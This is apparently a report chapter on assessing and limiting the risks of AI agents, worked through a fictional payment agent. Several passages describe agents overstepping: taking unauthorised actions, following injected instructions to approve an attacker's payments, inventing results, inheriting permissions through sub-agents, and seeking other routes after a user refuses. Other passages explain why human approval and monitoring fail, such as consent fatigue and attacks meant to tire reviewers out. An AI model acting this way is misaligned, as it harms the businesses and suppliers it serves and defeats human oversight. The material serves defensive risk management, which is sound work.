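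Attacks are even harder to quantify, because their frequency depends on how many people try. A test can estimate how often an injected email succeeds, but not how many hostile emails will arrive next year. The developer can enter a wide range, such as 1 to 100 emails a year, and see whether the decision changes across it. If a control is worth its cost even at one email a year, the developer does not need a better estimate. A reasonable compromise is to sort the whole register with the matrix and simulate only the few risks where the decision is expensive or the rating is close to a boundary.

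### Adding up the risk from many agents

A matrix rates one risk at a time and has no rule for how many Low risks make a Moderate one. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. Every agent falls in the Rare row, and each agent's owner might reasonably accept the risk. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The company should expect a serious failure roughly every other year, but no entry in its register would show this.

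Suppose the 40 agents share a model, and half of each agent's 2% risk of failure comes from a flaw in that model that would make them all fail in the same year. The other half comes from independent causes. The chance of at least one failure drops to about 34%, because more of the failures happen together. But the chance of five or more in the same year rises from about 0.1% to just over 1%, and nearly all of that is the chance that all 40 fail.

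The company should therefore give the shared model its own entry in the register, with an impact rating based on all 40 agents. For independent failures, it can add up the yearly frequencies and rate the total, which here is 0.8 failures a year. Rating the total also keeps a large risk from being overlooked because a team has split it into many small ones and rated each one Low.

### Sorting agents into tiers

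Some organisations rate the whole agent, rather than each risk, to decide how much scrutiny it needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) describes a scheme for this, in which the assessor scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. The last column below gives plausible scores for the booking agent.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Booking agent |
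|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human in the loop for every action | No real-time oversight | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority over transactions | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user | Enterprise-wide or public | 3 |
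| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 3 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Regulated or most valuable | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Combines data across sessions | 3 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | External paths | 3 |

The assessor then averages the scores and separately assigns an autonomy level from L1, where the user directs everything, to L5, where the user can only watch. An agent is High risk if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5. Otherwise, it is Medium if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is Low only if every dimension scores 1. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 raise a borderline case to Medium.

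Under these rules the average never affects the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Low. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of twelve scores, one is Low, 4,095 are Medium and the remaining 99% are High. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but of Liu and colleagues' seven examples, four are still High, three are Medium and none is Low, even though one is a tool that only suggests code.

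They chose this rule so that no number of low scores could offset one serious danger. A decision support system that reads regulated data, for example, averages only 1.42 but still rates High. For the booking agent, the High tier is a sensible warning, but it doesn't help to compare two designs. The agent averages 2.5 and scores 3 on seven dimensions, so the developer could remove its long-term memory and require approval for every action, and it would still rate High.

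Liu and colleagues present no validation. They call the example scores illustrative and acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently. One of their scores seems wrong. They give a typical payment agent a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only systems, although they describe it as executing transactions. If the agent has full authority to execute them, it should score 3, which would raise the agent from Medium to High.

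Averaging has the opposite fault, because low scores can hide a high one. Roval's *AI agent risk classification*, a vendor's guide, scores data sensitivity, decision authority and blast radius from 1 to 4 and by default takes a simple average. An advisory agent that reads medical records for one user would score 4 for data sensitivity and 1 for each of the others. Its average of 2.0 puts it in the Medium tier despite the sensitive data. One useful rule in the guide is to score the data an agent has permission to reach, whatever its instructions tell it to use.

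### Tracking dimensions instead of fixed categories

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, object to giving an agent a permanent label, because the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and its use can change gradually. They propose tracking three dimensions over time: who makes the decisions, how independently the system operates, and who is responsible when it fails. An organisation would still use categories, but would define them by thresholds on these dimensions and adjust the thresholds as evidence accumulates. They compare this to credit scoring, where a bank keeps measuring borrowers the same way but changes the score it requires when the economy or its appetite for risk changes.

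A fixed tier can miss changes in how much people rely on a system. In their hospital example, a diagnostic system may begin as an adviser, but if doctors almost never override it, it is effectively making the decisions. The hospital can detect this by tracking how often doctors override it. On the booking platform, the developer might reject 10% of the agent's drafts in the first month and 0.5% in the sixth. The agent's permissions and TrustX score for autonomy would be the same, but the human check might have become a formality.

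Khoo and colleagues find the idea appealing but doubt that organisations can measure the dimensions accurately or set the right thresholds. Engin and Hand accept that validated measures don't exist yet, and offer no empirical data. They answer that credit scoring also began as a rough proposal. Credit scoring is easier to check, though, because a bank soon learns which borrowers failed to repay, while a company may wait years for an agent to fail seriously.

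Adjustable thresholds also conflict with the rule of fixing the ratings before scoring, because a manager could move a threshold to let a favoured project through. Engin and Hand warn against constant change, though mainly because it would confuse the people who have to comply. An organisation could change its thresholds only on set dates and record the reason each time.

Even a good measure can be hard to interpret. If the developer rejects fewer drafts, the agent may have improved, or the developer may have stopped reading them. The developer could find out by asking a colleague to add a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and counting how many they catch.

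## Setting risk appetite and turning it into limits

After assessors rate a risk High on a matrix, someone still has to decide whether the organisation will accept it. That decision depends on the organisation's risk appetite, tolerance and capacity.

### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Risk appetite is the risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims, and risk tolerance is the measurable limit that applies this appetite to one activity. Risk capacity is the most the organisation could lose and still meet its obligations. An organisation chooses its appetite and tolerances, but its capacity depends on its cash, debts and legal duties.

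Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. It has £400,000 in the bank and needs £100,000 for wages, so its risk capacity is £300,000. The board will accept losses of up to £60,000 a year from payment errors and fraud in return for faster purchasing. The finance director then sets a tolerance of £25,000 for any one incident involving the agent, so two incidents at that limit in a year would stay within the £60,000.

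The board should set the appetite because it answers to the owners for the whole company. Managers set tolerances within that appetite for the activities they run, and the finance director works out the capacity. IMDA similarly makes board members and senior executives responsible for defining what agents may do, including which data they may use. The company also has to check the combined total of its tolerances. If it ran twelve agents on the same model, each with a tolerance of £25,000, one shared fault could cost £300,000, its entire capacity.

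### Why "low appetite for AI risk" decides nothing

If the board writes only that it has "a low appetite for AI risk", the head of purchasing could read this as permission for an agent to pay any invoice up to £2,000, since each one is small, while the security team could read it as a ban on any agent that moves money. Both readings fit the words, so the company still doesn't know whether it may deploy the agent. The statement also sets one appetite for all AI risks, although the company might accept a late payment but not a leaked contract.

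A more useful statement gives the aim, the losses the board will accept and the ones it won't:

> We will accept losses of up to £60,000 a year from payment errors and fraud in return for paying suppliers faster. We will not accept an agent that can change a contract or read staff records.

Managers can turn this into limits that software or a named person enforces.

| Subject | Limit on the payment agent | What enforces it |
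|---|---|---|
| Data | Invoices and purchase orders only | Read permissions in the finance system |
| Actions | Pays invoices, but cannot change contracts or suppliers' bank details | Write permissions in the finance system |
| Money | £25,000 a day in total | The payment system |
| Reversibility | Payments leave at 5 p.m., and staff can cancel them until then | A queue in the payment system |
| Autonomy | A person handles any supplier the company has not paid before | A list of approved payees |
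| Time to stop | Ten minutes, and the agent runs only in office hours | A duty manager and a timer |

IMDA prefers limits like these to instructions in a prompt. Where an organisation cannot make a limit deterministic, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review to catch failures. It also warns that some changes are hard to reverse because they create obligations, as a contract or a sale does.

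The organisation should rehearse stopping the agent to check that it can do so within the time limit. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) view that stopping the agent's process may not be enough. The duty manager may also have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. If that takes an hour the first time someone tries it, the organisation cannot rely on its ten-minute limit.

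### The procurement agent in figures

When the attacker approves payments in the procurement scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, no alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the payments come from a trusted agent. The agencies give no amounts, but the invented company's figures can supply them. A simple formula gives the exposure:

exposure = actions per day × value per action × days until someone stops the agent

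With 50 payments of £2,000 over one day, the exposure is £100,000, four times the tolerance.

The number and value of payments used in the calculation have to be the maximums the system permits. An agent that usually makes 50 payments a day could make 5,000 if nothing prevents it, and an attacker has no reason to keep to the usual amounts. In this example, the payment system enforces both maximums. On an ordinary day the agent handles 30 invoices for £200, 15 for £800 and five for £2,000, a total of £28,000.

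| Added limit | Most that can go astray in a day | Left for a person on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | Nothing |
| 12 payments a day | £24,000 | 38 invoices |
| £25,000 a day in total | £25,000 | 2 invoices |
| Approval of payments over £500 | £25,000, plus any bad payment a person approves | 20 invoices |
| Payee list | £100,000, but only to known suppliers | 5 invoices from new suppliers |

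The daily total protects the company almost as well as the limit of 12 payments, and it leaves a person two invoices to handle instead of 38. An attacker would make the largest payments they could, while most ordinary invoices are small, so the daily total restricts an attacker much more than it restricts ordinary work. The approval rule takes an hour of someone's time a day if each check takes three minutes, and it depends on that person reading what they approve.

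The payee list limits who can receive money, but not how much can leave. An outsider gets nothing, and an honest supplier will usually return a mistaken payment. If the company recovered 80% of £100,000, it would lose £20,000, which is within the tolerance. The list isn't enough alone, because a dishonest supplier on it would return nothing. It is also useless if the agent can edit suppliers' bank details. The company should combine the list with the daily total, which together leave at most seven invoices a day for a person to handle.

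The daily total limits only one day's loss. If an attack began on a Friday and the agent worked through the weekend, the company could lose £75,000 before anyone looked on Monday. Slow detection is likely in the agencies' scenario, so the company needs the timer. Someone should also compare the bank statement with the purchase orders every morning. The queue in the payment system could prevent the loss if someone checks it before 5 p.m.

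The cap works even if nobody notices an attack that day. Stopping the agent sooner could in theory replace it. If the payment system allowed six payments an hour and someone stopped the agent within two hours, the attacker could take £24,000, and only two of the day's 50 invoices would have to wait. But someone would have to notice the attack within those two hours, even though it set off no alert.

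The formula leaves out contracts, which the attacker in the scenario can also change. One altered contract could commit the company to spending more than all the payments combined, and a limit on total daily payments would not prevent it. The company is better off removing the agent's permission to change contracts and having its staff make the changes.

### Three official positions on which agents to allow

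The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they also advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies don't specify whether a task must be low-risk before or after controls are applied. The payment agent could lose £100,000 in a day, so it would be ruled out if risk is judged before controls, though the limit on its daily total might make it acceptable if risk is judged afterwards. The agencies also give advice on approving high-stakes actions, which an organisation that kept strictly to low-risk tasks would have little use for.

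IMDA sets no such restriction. An organisation weighs the benefits of each use against its risk, which it judges by a list of factors.

| Affects the impact | Affects the likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the field and the task can tolerate | How freely the agent chooses its steps |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
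| Whether it can change data, and how many actions it has | Whether an outside party supplies or runs the agent |
| Whether someone can reverse its actions | Complexity of the whole system |

The organisation then limits the risk by design. It applies least privilege, makes the agent follow a set procedure where one exists, and prepares a way to take the agent offline. Finally, it decides whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

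The payment agent does badly on tolerance of error and reversibility, but better on complexity, because matching an invoice to an order is a simple task. IMDA gives no weights and no cut-off, so two companies could apply the same factors and reach opposite decisions. That makes sense if one of them has ten times the capacity of the other, but the lack of weights and a cut-off also lets a company that is determined to deploy an agent justify doing so.

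IMDA is firmer about OpenClaw, the agent on the booking platform. It advises against running OpenClaw as supplied in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The booking developer's set-up goes against this advice.

The NCSC's position is more about the organisation's control over the agent than about the task. In a May 2026 blog post, reprinted by New Business, it tells organisations that an agent is not ready for deployment if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The payment agent could pass this test with its daily total and morning check. A supplier's tool that only summarises meetings could fail it if the supplier won't disclose where the recordings go. "Understand" has to be read modestly, because the NCSC also describes these models' workings as notoriously difficult to interpret. A company can know exactly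 which payments its agent can make without knowing why it made a particular one.

The NCSC published more detailed interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. According to Turner, an organisation should determine how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk to accept before choosing controls. If the consequences of a failure would exceed its tolerance, it should add safeguards to those already in the model, as Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* also reports. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, adds that organisations should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to their risk tolerance.

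The NCSC's August advice is closer to Singapore's approach than to the rule about low-risk tasks, even though the NCSC helped to write that rule. The NCSC may not have changed its position, since the August advice is mainly for organisations that expect to give agents a lot of autonomy. Formal guidance will replace the August advice.

It can also be hard to show that a task is low-risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for finding the least risky defensive actions to automate, which are often those that advise a person. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk.

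A company can make a reasonable case for a payment agent under IMDA's approach if it has capped its exposure in the payment system and checked that the cap works. If it hasn't worked out its exposure, it has no good grounds for going beyond the agencies' rule.

### What companies had deployed by 2026

IMDA includes accounts from companies that already use agents, and several of them go beyond low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

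| Company | What its agents do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos (business software) | Handle internal IT requests | Full automation for 60% of requests, an engineer's approval for 30%, no agent for 10% |
| Bank of Singapore (private bank owned by OCBC) | Draft memos on the source of a client's wealth | People check the drafts and make every decision |
| Terminal 3 (data privacy) | Calculate and pay salaries | A payment ceiling for each monthly run |
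| MSD (medicines) | Help to write and review clinical documents | More review at higher levels of autonomy |
| Stability Solutions (blockchain) | 26 agents work around the clock in almost every part of the company | Staff vet outsiders' messages to its public agent |

Dayos sorted its IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent may handle password resets and access requests without an engineer because Dayos considers them fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. That classification seems too generous, because Dayos can cancel access it granted by mistake but can't undo what an intruder read in the meantime.

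Before each run, Terminal 3 declares a ceiling equal to the total of base salaries plus a margin. With salaries of £200,000 and a margin of 5%, for example, the agent could overpay by at most £10,000, and the ceiling would never block a normal month's payroll. A ceiling on the total doesn't stop the right amount from going to the wrong accounts. Terminal 3 deals with this by keeping salaries and bank details in protected hardware that checks each action, so the agent never sees them. Payroll is sensitive, so a strict reading of the agencies' rule would forbid this agent, but the design removes much of the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

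Stability Solutions departs furthest from the agencies' advice. The agencies warn against broad access, but it designed its internal system to have as much of the company's information as possible. It is much stricter with its public agent, which has its own memory and a selected set of data. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default confines outside vendors' agents to those vendors' own products, because the agents may be untested across several platforms.

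These accounts show that companies use agents for payments, client wealth and security requests, usually with people or fixed limits at the most dangerous points. They are weak evidence that these arrangements are safe, because the companies supplied them to a government that wanted good examples, and none reports how often its agent failed or what the failures cost.

### The gap in US bank rules

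US bank regulators have long issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a faulty or misused model, such as one that scores borrowers. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and says they are "not within the scope of this guidance".

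The exclusion matters because the guidance covers much of what a bank needs to decide about an agent. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has sections on development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products. The OCC also rescinded its 2011 guidance, so a bank can't rely on that instead. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the new text is expected to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, which probably also have the most agents.

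Banks are not free to do as they like. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, quotes the regulators' next sentence, which leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own risk management and governance. Other laws on what banks do with AI output still apply. The exclusion takes away a benchmark more than a binding duty because, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They will criticise it if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. KPMG adds that the regulators plan to request information about generative and agentic AI. Until they issue something more specific, a US bank has to write its own risk tolerance for an agent and be ready to defend it to an examiner.

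### Raising autonomy in stages

An organisation can change an agent's level of autonomy over time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend starting with little access and independence, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce them. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, in which a person approves every action, works alongside the agent and approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or just observes. The invented company could plan its stages like this.

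| Stage | What the payment agent does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepares payments, and a person makes them | 300 correct payments in a row, and no successful attack in a test |
| 2 | Pays known suppliers up to £500 | 3,000 correct payments in a row, and a second attack test |
| 3 | Pays known suppliers up to £2,000, within the daily total | None: this is the highest stage |

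At 50 payments a day, stage 1 takes six working days. As with clean test runs, 300 correct payments in a row suggest an error rate below about 1%. That is enough for small payments to known suppliers, but stage 2 requires 3,000 correct payments, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.1%. At 30 small invoices a day, this takes 100 working days. A manager will want to shorten stage 2, so the company should decide beforehand who can approve that. techUK (2026), a trade association, also calls for clarity about who decides where greater autonomy is justified.

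A clean record is very weak evidence that the agent can withstand attacks, because perhaps nobody tried one. The first two stages therefore also require a test with hostile invoices. The agent should return to stage 1 if it makes any payment to an account that isn't on the list, or if the company replaces its model or harness, since the record was collected with the old one.

Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running agents in office hours first and adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. For this company, even a perfect record wouldn't justify weekend running. To keep a loss from Friday to Sunday within £25,000, it would have to lower the limit on the daily total to about £8,300, which is far less than the £28,000 of invoices it handles on an ordinary day.

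An agent must not be able to expand its own authority. The agencies want designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval, and want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from taking on riskier ones. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisor cannot be reached.

### Deciding not to use an agent

Government cyber security agencies agree that some work needs no agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to consider cutting or dropping low-value processes. The NCSC, in the post that New Business reprinted, asks organisations whether they could simplify or remove a process, or automate it with less risk.

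If a person takes three minutes to process an invoice, 50 invoices a day take two and a half hours. At £20 an hour and 250 working days a year, the payment agent would save £12,500 a year if it handled all of them. One loss of £25,000 every two years would cancel out that saving.

If the 30 invoices for £200 were for regular orders, a script could pay each one that matched a purchase order and a delivery note, and no message could make it do anything else. The script would save £7,500 a year, so the agent would add only £5,000 a year by handling the other 20 invoices. One loss of £25,000 every five years would cancel that benefit. The company could also ask its regular suppliers to send one invoice a month, which might leave very little to automate.

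A company with 5,000 varied invoices a day would get a different result. Its saving would be larger because it has more work, but its tolerance for one incident might be the same. In that case, a £25,000 limit on total daily payments would hold up most of its ordinary payments, so it would need a larger tolerance or a different kind of limit.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance moves part of a financial loss to an insurer. It doesn't make the loss less likely, and it can't restore a deleted database or a customer's trust. Suppose the company's policy pays up to £250,000 for a loss, but the company must bear the first £10,000. If the agent causes a £25,000 loss, the company gets back £15,000 at most.

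Whether the company gets a payout depends on the policy's exclusions and definitions. A computer fraud policy may cover only losses caused by an intruder, which would exclude a payment the agent sent to the wrong supplier by mistake. A policy against staff dishonesty may cover only employees, and an agent is not an employee. In the agencies' scenario, the attacker uses a valid identity and leaves logs that look normal, so the company might struggle to prove that there was an attack. A policy may also require the company to keep the controls it described when it applied, so the company could lose its cover by switching off the payee list for a busy week.

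These gaps may be common. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. However, that growth may have started from very few cases, and an insurer can learn little about an agent's payments from a lawsuit over generated text.

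The company should ask its insurer to confirm in writing which of three or four events from its risk register the policy covers, such as an injected instruction, a mistaken payment and damage to a third party's system. Until the insurer answers, the company should compare the whole loss with its tolerance, as if it had no insurance.

A contract can also shift some of the loss to the agent's supplier. IMDA advises organisations to cover security, performance guarantees and data protection in these contracts, and to recheck the deployment against their risk tolerance if gaps remain.

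### Who signs for the remaining risk

A named person has to accept the residual risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. The NCSC considers people accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they give it, the safeguards around it and the consequences.

Nobody should be able to accept a loss larger than they could approve as spending. At the invented company, the finance director can accept £25,000 for one incident. A plan that could cost more goes to the board, and nobody should accept one that could exceed the company's capacity. The team that built the agent shouldn't sign off on the risk, because it has a stake in the launch. The security team should advise but not sign off either, because it doesn't receive the benefit that justifies the risk. According to IMDA, PwC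 Singapore divides the work similarly for an agent that drafts reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for it, and a separate technology risk team supports the assessment and advises on controls.

The NCSC wants the people responsible for an agent to have both the power and the incentive to intervene. For example, if the head of purchasing earns a bonus for every invoice that goes out on time, someone else should have the authority to stop the agent.

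The signed record can be short, but it should have an end date:

> Until 31 March, the finance director accepts a possible loss of £25,000 in one day from the payment agent at stage 2. The agent pays only suppliers on the approved list and runs only on weekdays. If nobody has compared the bank statement with the purchase orders by 10 a.m., the duty manager switches the agent off.

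## What assessments miss when agents interact, change and outpace review

Even a careful assessment can miss risks, because assessors usually look at one agent, at one time, from its owner's point of view. The finance director approved one payment agent, working alone, as it was on the day of signing. By the approval's end date, the agent may be taking tasks from another agent, running on a newer model and sending its approver more requests than anyone can read. Suppliers who never saw the assessment may bear some of the losses.

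### Agents that pass separately and fail together

Suppose the company replaces its payment agent with three agents. A planning agent divides the day's invoices into tasks, a retrieval agent finds the matching purchase orders, and an execution agent makes the payments. IMDA points out that an organisation can then set each agent's tools and permissions separately, which is an advantage. The retrieval agent can only read, so its assessor rates a leak as the worst outcome. The execution agent pays only invoices that the retrieval agent has matched to an order, so its assessor rates a wrong payment as unlikely. But if the retrieval agent reports a match that doesn't exist, the execution agent pays the invoice, and an agent that can only read has in effect caused the payment.

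The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe how a failure could spread through a system with the same three kinds of agent:

1. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes the agents replan repeatedly and pass each other ambiguous subtasks.
2. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system, and some parts of it fail.
3. Agents then invent results, which other agents accept as true.
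4. One agent selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool. Its instructions compromise a second agent, spread false information and give access to sensitive documents.

The agencies offer this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But the number of tasks created in the first step could grow quickly. If each failed task creates three new tasks and all of those fail too, one invoice produces 364 tasks after five rounds. A limit of two rounds would keep the total to 13.

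False results are harder to notice than an overload, because the other agents seem to confirm them. All three agents may record that an invoice matches an order when only one has looked at the order. Shared tools can have a similar effect. If all three use a search service with an old copy of the supplier list, they will make the same mistake even if none relies on another's output. Each assessor may treat the service as a minor component, so nobody rates the risk of every agent getting wrong data from it at once.

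Delegation can also put agents outside the assessment. The agencies warn that agents may create sub-agents and follow long chains of delegation that operators cannot always see. For example, a sub-agent could inherit permission to make payments even though nobody has assessed it.

The company should therefore assess the three agents together as well as separately. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the retrieval agent has two of the three risky properties, because it reads suppliers' invoices and private records. The execution agent also has two, because it can access and change a sensitive system. Each agent passes the rule on its own, but together they have all three properties.

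The next step is to reduce what each agent has to take on trust. The execution agent could send the payment system only an invoice number, and the payment system could look up the order, the amount and the payee itself. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a more general technique called information flow control, in which software labels data and tracks the labels through the agent's context. The software could then prevent text in an outside invoice from setting a bank account number. The paper presents this as a vision for future agents, and notes that most of the research covers only indirect prompt injection. Labels also record where data came from, not whether it is true, so an invented match from the company's own retrieval agent could still carry a trusted label.

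The agencies also recommend chaos testing, which means breaking parts of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. The company could switch off the purchase-order search for ten minutes on a copy of the system and check that the execution agent pays nothing.

### Changes after approval

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examine how safeguards can weaken while everyone does their job. They study a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Among other methods, they use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ways that ordinary variations in the work of people and software can combine to cause harm.

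In one of the patterns they describe, managers grant more and more exceptions to the agent's permissions, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers handle more code under unchanged rules. Each decision is sensible on its own, but all respond to the same pressure for speed, so the safeguards weaken together. In another pattern, a new model changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring still suits the old one.

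Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and have not confirmed that these patterns occur in practice. The payment agent's figures show why an assessor should check for them anyway. If one manager raised the limit on total daily payments from £25,000 to £40,000 for a busy month, and another let the agent run on Saturdays, an attack that began on a Friday could cost £80,000 before anyone looked on Monday. That is more than the board will accept in a year, although neither manager made a drastic change.

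An agent's output can also change the standard people judge it by. Carlucci and colleagues describe a codebase in which the agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation, so reviewers compare its new code with its old code. If the payment agent overpaid a supplier for three months, the inflated price would become the usual one, and a check for unusual amounts would not flag it.

The company won't catch these changes with a review date alone. IMDA added advice on change management to version 1.5 of its framework because a small change can have a large effect, especially in a complex system. The company could use the following triggers for a new assessment.

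| What changes | Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A new credential, new write access or a higher limit, even for a week | The map and the exposure calculation |
| Memory | The agent stores a new kind of record, or another agent gains write access to its memory | Tests with planted entries |
| Tools | A new tool, a new version or an edited description | The attack trees that include the tool |
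| Model or harness | Any new version, including one the supplier installs | The failure-rate test |
| Workload | Twice as many actions a day as at approval | The yearly likelihood and the review load |
| Other agents | Another agent starts to act on this one's output | A joint test of both |
| Events | A near miss, or a published incident with the same component | The register entries it affects |

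Software can detect many of these triggers. At start-up, the harness could compare its settings, tool descriptions and model version with the approved ones and stop if any differ. The agencies recommend a similar comparison for the agent's goals. They also advise organisations to check regularly that their registry of agents matches the agents actually running.

An agent's memory changes too often for the company to reassess the agent each time, and a supplier might alter a hosted model without notice. A short nightly test would help with both. Suppose the agent failed 2% of requests at approval, and the company now tests a copy of it on 50 varied requests each night, with an alarm that goes off at four or more failures. If the failure rate is still 2%, the alarm will go off by chance about once in 56 nights. If a change has raised the rate to 10%, it will go off on about three nights in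 four.

Somebody also has to be responsible for reversing changes. In the published frameworks of AI developers, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person without naming the role in their frameworks. The payment company could avoid the problem by giving every exception an expiry date, so that the agent loses the extra permission unless somebody renews it.

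### Human approval as a partial control

Organisations often add human approval to lower a High rating, then score the risk as if the approver caught everything. The workload alone makes this doubtful. Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and the harness sends 5% of them to a person for approval. Reviewing those 100 requests at three minutes each would take five hours. A reviewer with only one hour a day would have 36 seconds per request.

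A person who had to review every action would need to make a decision roughly every 14 seconds throughout an eight-hour day. According to White in *Considerations for tackling agentic AI risks*, Ashley Zlatinov, who leads product public policy at Anthropic, warns that prompts "every 15 or 20 seconds" could lead to "consent fatigue", in which people dismiss them as they dismiss cookie banners.

An experiment shows that people also approve many actions they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people respond when an agent asks to do something beyond its task. Participants in the human-in-the-loop version approved 96 of 238 such requests (40.3%). Others wrote their own permission rules first, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that their rules passed on to them. The two figures are not directly comparable,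 because the rules determined which requests people saw. Overall, though, the version with user-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop version in the initial sample of 94 people. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

Outside experiments, some people stop looking at the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports don't show how often automatic approval goes well, so they can't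 be used to calculate a failure rate.

A high approval rate can also be hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted agents more often. An organisation that counts only rejected requests would miss those interruptions.

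Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information needed to judge an action, and more time would not solve this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant facts may lie outside the action itself. Suppose an agent asks on Monday to copy the supplier list to a shared folder, and on Thursday to let an outside accountant open that folder. Each request is reasonable, but together they give the accountant every supplier's bank details. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. Carlucci and colleagues add that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

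The assessor should therefore treat human approval as only a partial safeguard. Suppose the agents attempt ten harmful actions in a year, the harness sends eight of them to a person, and the person rejects 60% of those. Approval then stops about five of the ten. In MATRA's terms, the attack's residual chance of success is closer to Moderate than to Low. The 60% comes from one small experiment, so the company should measure its own reviewers' rejection rate by sending them deliberately wrong requests. IMDA also recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer typically approves two-page contracts in four seconds, the assessor should not count that approval as a safeguard.

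Reviewers do better with fewer and clearer requests. If fixed rules in the payment system could settle 80 of the 100 daily requests, the remaining 20 would take one hour. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt should show whether the user can undo the action. The Singapore Consensus lists other options, such as reviewing the agent's plan before it starts. It also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks meant to tire reviewers out. The harness should therefore stop the agents when the queue grows too long.

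According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another route after a user denies permission. That helps if the user objected only to one file, but it looks like overreach if they objected to the whole task. A second button that cancels the task would let the user make that distinction.

### Harm to outsiders and responsibility for it

An asset list usually starts with what the organisation owns, so the impact ratings tend to measure its own losses. If the payment agent leaves an £8,000 invoice unpaid for a month, the company loses almost nothing and may rate the failure as Minor, but a small supplier might be unable to pay its staff. The booking developer's impact scale has a row for harm to outsiders, but it is useful only if the assessor works out who they are.

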